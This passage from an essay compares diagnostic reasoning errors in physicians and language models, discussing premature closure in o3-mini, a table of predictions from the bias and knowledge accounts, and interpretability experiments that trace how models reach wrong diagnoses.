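Choi and colleagues report what looks like an extreme case of premature closure. o3-mini scored 0.72 in their main test, where it received the correct impressions from earlier stages, but only 0.10 when it had to build on its own. It did not recover from any of its 275 wrong impressions.

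Wrong impressions may not explain all of this. The score had already fallen by 0.52 at the first stage, where neither test supplied an earlier impression, so something else about the set-up may have changed. And when the researchers replaced only the latest correct impression with a misleading one in 75 cases, o3-mini's score fell by no more than 0.05. A better test would follow the model's own wrong impressions while keeping everything else the same.

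### The clinical predictions, restated for models

The bias and knowledge accounts make conflicting predictions about experience, speed and correction. The predictions about speed need two versions for language models, because writing out the reasoning is a different process from chaining facts internally.

| | If quick association causes most errors | If missing knowledge causes most errors |
|---|---|---|
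| Experience | More medical training won't reduce errors (contradicted) | More medical training will reduce errors (supported) |
| Speed: written reasoning | Immediate diagnoses will be wrong more often than reasoned ones (supported for some models) | Writing out the reasoning will make little difference (contradicted for some models) |
| Speed: internal pathway | Wrong diagnoses will depend more on direct associations than right ones do (untested) | Direct associations and chains will both fail when the model lacks the knowledge (untested) |
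| Correction | Learning to question a first answer will correct errors (supported only for planted errors) | Supplying relevant knowledge will correct errors (weakly supported) |

The experience row is as unfair to the bias account here as it was for doctors.

The results on written reasoning are weaker evidence for the bias account than they might appear from the table. Writing out the steps also gives a model more computation, which could improve its score even if no tempting first answer had misled it.

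The untested row comes closest to the question of whether recall and inference produce different errors. The HIV case counts against the prediction on the left, but it is a single case, and no intervention confirmed what caused the error. To test the prediction, researchers would need to measure both routes in a few hundred diagnoses, including many wrong ones.

### Where the comparison fails

Studies of doctors often use time as a rough sign of how someone is thinking, but time can't be used this way to identify a model's internal pathway. Gemma used the same layers whether it linked thrush to HIV directly or through a series of lung infections.

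Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, criticise the common practice in AI research of treating a short prompt as System 1 and a request for step-by-step reasoning as System 2, and of assuming that System 1 gives the wrong answer. They also point out that models may already know the trick questions psychologists use. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about this problem, it gave the solution and explained what psychologists use it to test. A model that gets such a question right may be recalling the answer, so its success isn't good evidence of slow, careful reasoning.

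Doctors and models also have different limits. People can hold only about four chunks of information in working memory, according to research that Sánchez cites, and their performance declines with fatigue and interruptions. A written procedure such as deliberate reflection may help partly because the doctor no longer has to keep every finding in mind. A model can draw on every finding in its prompt at once and doesn't get tired. Its more likely problem in a single pass is running out of layers after it finds an intermediate step such as preeclampsia. Writing things down can help both, but similar gains don't mean they were making the same kind of mistake.

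Related abilities may be less closely linked in a language model than in a person. We usually assume that a doctor who can explain a disease well can also recognise it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is risky for language models, because many partly independent mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. Human thought also involves many processes, as they acknowledge, but people's relevant abilities go together reliably enough for the assumption to work. In Fan and colleagues' results, for example, the textbook-trained model was better at listing a disease's symptoms than the one trained on patients, but worse at diagnosing from symptoms. Whether a model "knows" a disease can therefore depend on whether it is asked for the symptoms or the diagnosis, which makes it harder to decide when missing knowledge caused an error.

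Models are much easier to study than doctors in one respect, because researchers can run one model on the same case repeatedly and change a single part of its computation each time. A doctor who sees the same case twice remembers it, and two doctors never know exactly the same things. Suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude came close to showing what a doctor would have asked if preeclampsia had never come to mind. Experimenters can make a diagnosis come to mind more easily for a doctor, but they can't keep the doctor from thinking of it.

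Even this kind of experiment can miss the cause of a wrong diagnosis if the model has a backup circuit. Queloz and Beckmann describe work in which two largely separate circuits could each perform the same task, and one contributed more when the other was disabled.
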